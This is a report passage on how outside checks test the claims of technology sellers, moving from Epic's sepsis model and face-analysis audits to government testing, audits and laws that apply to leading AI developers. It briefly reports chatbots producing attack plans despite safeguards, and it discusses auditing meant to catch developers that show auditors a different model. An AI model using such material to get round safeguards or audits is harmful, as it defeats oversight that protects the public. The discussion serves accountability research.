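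Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool after its release in 2018. Such tools are often judged by the chance that they give a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

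Epic's figures could be accurate and still not support what customers took them to mean, as with some AI benchmarks. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. That definition left out the delays and missed cases that an early warning should prevent. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and ignored any score that came after a doctor had intervened.

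*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of outside tests of Epic's tools. Most of the other tools scored higher than the sepsis tool, but the one for missed appointments scored lower.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
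| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of the gaps reflect differences in the patients tested. Two of the three outside tests of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients. The third covered older people in general and gave a result of 0.82.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis tool in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis and adapted it to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83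 to 0.86. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same hospitals.

Epic's claims about the new version therefore held up well, with two reservations. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed within an hour and before a blood count was available. When they set the tool to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

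The 2021 study may have prompted Epic's changes, since the new version addressed the study's main criticisms, but Epic might have improved the tool anyway. Many hospitals were slower to respond. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

### Naming the companies

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies their results in December and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

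| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

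All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Kairos and Amazon, which the audit had not named, had results in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. That suggests public naming led to the improvements, but nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Buolamwini was also judging the effect of an audit she had led.

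The second audit was necessary because IBM's own test counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

The improvement didn't extend to all uses of the technology. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling such software to US police. Protests over racial equality strongly influenced the timing, so the audit was only part of the reason for these decisions.

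### What did the successful checks have in common?

The last two rows of the table are failures.

| Check | Independent of the seller | Access | Test fixed in advance | Bad results published | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Partly | Full | Yes | Usually, for large trials | Weak | Positive trials fell from 57% to 8% |
| Review of older drugs | Yes | Existing studies | Standard only | Yes | Removal from sale | Almost a third of drugs judged were ineffective |
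| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Yes | Full | Yes | To the regulator | Lower pay for auditors, sanctions for plants | False reports fell by 80% |
| Wall Street settlement | Partly | Full | No | Through ratings | Over $1.4 billion | Bias fell at banks that settled |
| CASP | Yes | Predictions only | Yes | Yes | Reputation | No measure of its effect on hype |
| Tests of Epic's sepsis tool | Yes | Scores and patient records | Partly | Yes | Reputation | 0.63, against Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 |
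| Face-analysis audit | Yes | Same as a customer | Yes | Yes, with names | Reputation | Errors fell at all three named companies |
| Ordinary audits in Gujarat | No | Full | Yes | Rarely reported | Severe on paper | 29% of readings falsely within limits |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | No | Extensive | No | Through ratings | Weak | 83% of one agency's top-rated mortgage securities downgraded |

In both failures, the seller chose and paid the checker. Both checkers had good access, while the face-analysis audit succeeded with no more access than a customer had. Fixed tests and severe penalties weren't enough in Gujarat, where the auditors had little reason to report a violation and nobody routinely checked their work.

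Penalties seem to matter most when customers don't react to bad results. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved without being fined, perhaps because each could see its rivals' scores. But many hospitals kept using Epic's old tool, and bias persisted at the Wall Street banks that weren't part of the settlement. Liability also had the largest effect in the laboratory markets for credence goods.

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, which can combine in 32 ways even if each is only present or absent. The cases also aren't a random sample. Researchers are more likely to study a check that they expect to work, and both failures are well known because of their conflicts of interest, so they would be expected to share that feature. The results aren't comparable either, because some measure how inflated the old claims were and others measure how much behaviour changed.

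The Gujarat study provides the strongest evidence because Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned plants to the two auditing systems. Their method relied on repeat measurements. Two competent people sampling the same chimney a few days apart should usually get similar readings, so a large, consistent gap suggests that one of them is cheating. But two honest testers of an AI model can get very different scores on the same tasks, as Anthropic and METR did. Before paying AI testers for accuracy, a regulator would therefore have to specify the tools, prompts and number of attempts.

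## Which checks now apply to the leading AI companies?

As of December 2026, the leading AI developers face government testers, private auditors, new AI laws, and older laws against deceiving customers and investors. The table compares these checks.

| Check | Who pays the checker | Access | Are bad results published? | Cost of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Sometimes | None set by law |
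| US government testing | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | Rarely | No set penalty, but the government has blocked models |
| Private evaluators | Donors or the developer | Usually the same as a customer's | Often up to the developer | Reputation |
| California's SB 53 | Taxpayers | Company reports | In the company's own summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Taxpayers | The regulator can demand the model | Mainly to the regulator | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
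| Consumer law | Taxpayers | Company records | Yes, in official complaints | Repayments and bans |
| Investor law | Taxpayers or investors' lawyers | Company records, if a case gets far enough | Yes, in court | Potentially billions of dollars |

### Testers that companies can turn away

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it doesn't depend on developers for income, but it does depend on them for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

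Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although it had given similar US organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before its release. Later that month, the White House wanted to review new American models before the British saw them, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined a British test for the second time in a month. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access after all, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

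According to the theory of unravelling, buyers should treat a refusal as bad news about the product. But buyers couldn't tell whether Anthropic feared a bad result, wanted to please the White House or had some other reason.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements with developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

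The public learns little from these tests. The centre's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts where the two companies described security improvements they had made after government testing. Keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it is sensible, but if the developer writes the account, readers are likely to hear mostly about problems it has solved.

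President Trump's June 2026 order added a review of models' hacking abilities, with a classified benchmark. The government has good reasons for secrecy, since a published test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the White House planned to show even the general framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when officials announced that the tests were ready, they didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report the results.

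The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't take money from AI developers. Adding them would slow the process somewhat but separate the people who write the test from those who judge the results.

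### How voluntary is the US review?

The order lets a company refuse the review, and the Congressional Research Service warns that refusals could leave gaps. In practice, refusing the government may harm a company's business. In June, the administration imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it worried that people could get round the safeguards, and the company suspended both models for all users. Anthropic described the weakness as "potential" and "narrow", according to IT Pro. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

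Anthropic got its models back only after weeks of negotiation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes a further change that would require OpenAI and Anthropic to get government approval for the partners that receive their most sensitive models. A White House official nevertheless called participation "voluntary".

The government can therefore stop a dangerous model without a law that requires testing. But this power doesn't specifically punish false claims, and it may encourage some. A developer that reports a dangerous ability risks having its product blocked, and may be able to keep selling it by understating the ability.

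The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, publishes its findings. In November it reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks despite their safeguards, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*.

### How deep should an audit go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys private testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the evaluators published. Some evaluators also depended on the developers for funding.

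Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can establish | Expected to be practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true | Already |
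| AAL-2 | Months or more | Parts of the inner workings of several systems, training logs, past incidents and staff | Whether the company ran its tests as described, and how it makes safety decisions | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | Every model, decision and relevant employee | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Whether the company is seriously deceiving its auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

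The dates for the two highest levels assumed that someone would soon invest heavily in the necessary technology.

Higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer may have a well-protected public product but also an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers. The break-ins of 2026 happened in the companies' own testing, so an audit limited to the public product could have missed the danger. An audit also goes out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

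They recommend AAL-1 for every developer of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which by their account had barely reached AAL-1. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first such audits, and mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's incidents came closer to AAL-2, but it covered particular incidents rather than the whole company. All these audits were voluntary, so none obliges a company to accept a deeper one.

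A developer can gain some prestige from outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a variety of outside testers. But a company that expects a poor result may be better off avoiding such tests.

The proposal doesn't settle who should pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund sharply reduced false reports, but this required a regulator with the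 power to impose both changes.

Customers and insurers could create demand for audits without a new law. Miles Brundage, who founded the institute AVERI to promote AI auditing, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might insist on audits before buying a model, and insurers before selling a policy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they pay when an audit misses something. They also stand to gain if audits and insurance become standard. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has donated to AVERI, and two of its staff are among the proposal's many authors.

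### What the new laws punish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

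That is very little for a leading developer. In the earlier example, a thorough safety test paid for itself only if damages exceeded $200 million. An official finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk could still cost the company far more than the fine, through lost customers and private lawsuits.

The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, so one that relied entirely on its own staff could comply by disclosing that.

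SB 53 defines "catastrophic" harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition generally doesn't cover false assurances that a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager. Brundage and colleagues found that neither California's law nor New York's covers risks such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm. This helps explain why the states that sued OpenAI in October relied on older consumer laws.

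New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It will impose similar duties and give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Office can demand documents and model access from a developer. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026), so there is hardly any record of how the office uses these powers.

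The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply with the law. For models that could pose the gravest risks, signatories promise to bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The developer initially judges whether the models are similar, so it could favour the answer that avoids outside evaluation. The developer sends its full report to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the law still applies to it.

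Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. A bill that combined light federal rules with a three-year block on conflicting state laws has stalled, according to Enterprise DNA. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three newer proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

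Liability had the largest effect in the credence-goods experiments, so on that evidence the SAFE AI Act addresses the right problem. Evaluators inside the companies might also help investigators trace harm to the developer.

### Small sellers and small payments

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated claims about AI, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026).

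One FTC case was against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that tests on general writing had found 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random if half the texts are AI-written. The company had also claimed to use a broad range of training material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the tool's model was trained mainly on academic writing. The final order of August 2025 didn't include a fine. It requires Workado to keep evidence for its accuracy claims, notify customers and report to the FTC for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2025).

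Air AI sold software that it said could replace human customer service staff. It also sold coaching and promised customers large earnings. The FTC alleged that the company had taken about $19 million from customers. CFO Dive reports that the settlement banned the company and its owners from selling business opportunities and included an $18 million judgment. Because they couldn't pay the full amount, they have to pay only $50,000 in compensation, about 26 cents for every $100 they allegedly took. The ban may still prevent further harm.

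DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes two more cases.

| Seller | Allegedly false claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A media company and two partners | Their AI chose advertisements by listening to conversations near people's devices | $930,000 in total |
| FBA Machine | Customers would earn a guaranteed income from AI-run online shops | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |

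The companies behind the "listening" service were reselling email lists at a large markup and used no voice data. Anyone who publicly worried that the software was spying on conversations was spreading criti-hype about a product that didn't exist.

None of these cases involved a leading AI developer. One reason may be that small sellers tend to make claims that are easy to disprove, such as a guaranteed income, whereas a claim to be "state of the art" can be true on one benchmark and false on another. Politics may also matter. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and in December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC now concentrates on what companies say about their products rather than on how customers might misuse them, so it can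 still act against a leading developer that makes a false claim.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that could apply to the leading chatbots. Under the proposal, an incorrect answer isn't necessarily illegal, but a company may be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how often its AI gets things wrong. A disclosure buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

The advertising industry also has its own review body, the National Advertising Division, whose decisions aren't legally binding. Fleischaker reports that the division has objected to demonstrations that imply performance the AI can't consistently deliver, and to productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. By that standard, a developer couldn't advertise a threefold speedup based only on a staff survey.

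### What investors can recover

The SEC has also started with smaller companies. In 2024 it took action against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI, and in 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to restaurants. Presto had claimed that its AI removed the need for human order-takers, but people were still helping with most orders.

Private lawsuits involve much larger sums. Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 (Randall, 2026, *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*). The 15 suits made up 13% of the main group of filings but accounted for $385 billion (73%) of the $529 billion in alleged losses.

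The $529 billion is how far companies' market values fell at the end of the periods covered by the suits, not what the companies will pay, and a share price can fall for reasons unrelated to any false statement. Two AI-related suits accounted for $1.235 trillion, or two-thirds, of a broader measure that counts losses from the highest share price in each period. At least one of them must therefore concern one of the world's most valuable companies. Investors' suits have thus reached much larger businesses than the FTC's cases have, though the investors' claims are still only allegations.

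Anthropic's stock market listing in November added to its legal duties. It must publish regular financial reports, which its top executives must certify. Under a 1933 law, people who bought shares in the offering can also recover losses caused by an important false statement in the offering documents, without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83. If the discovery of such a statement pushed the price down to $60, buyers could claim up to about $22.5 billion (980 million × $23).

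That is more than 20,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But investors can sue only if the statement mattered to them and they lost money. In early December, the shares were trading well above $83. People harmed by a model have no claim under this law unless they also bought shares. Anthropic must have an outside accountant audit its accounts, but no US law requires it to hire anyone to audit its safety claims.

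### A claim anyone could check

Mathematicians can sometimes correct or confirm an AI company's claim within a day. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They had relied on a website that listed the problems as "open", but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, quickly explained that this meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The OpenAI executive who had made the most prominent claim deleted it.

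Finding those papers took a useful skill, but a different one from solving the problems. The correction was quick because the claim named specific problems and the person who knew their status could look up the papers. It would have been a mistake to conclude that AI couldn't do original mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the announcement, but people didn't have to trust the company, because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

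Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. The Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, and reading one line per second without a break would take a person 197 days. With Lean, people mainly had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof didn't rely on improper assumptions.

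Even this test covers only part of what a company might claim. Lean can't show how much of the work Claude did, how much the work cost or how many other problems the company tried without success. It wouldn't have caught the mistake about the Erdős problems either, because a solution can be correct without being new.

### Why there is no such test for safety

A safety claim is much harder to state exactly than a mathematical one. "This model won't help anyone build a biological weapon" covers every possible prompt, tool and attacker, and people disagree about how much assistance counts as help. Whether the claim is true also depends partly on what attackers already know and what materials they can buy. Unlike a proof, a safety test can become outdated, because a developer can change the model's safeguards the next day.

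Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* adds that the evidence may be sensitive. To prove that its safeguards work, a company might have to reveal trade secrets, users' private data or details that would help an attacker, whereas a mathematician can publish an entire proof without these risks.

Arms control offers a partial solution. Rival states have let each other's inspectors into nuclear weapons sites under rules that protect military secrets. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could similarly examine a developer's evidence and publish only their conclusions. He also proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose cheating, such as a company showing auditors a different model from the one it uses.

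Auditors may be able to catch that kind of cheating themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to compare the audited model with the one on sale. A match would be good evidence that customers are getting the model the auditors tested, though the auditors could still have missed a danger in it.
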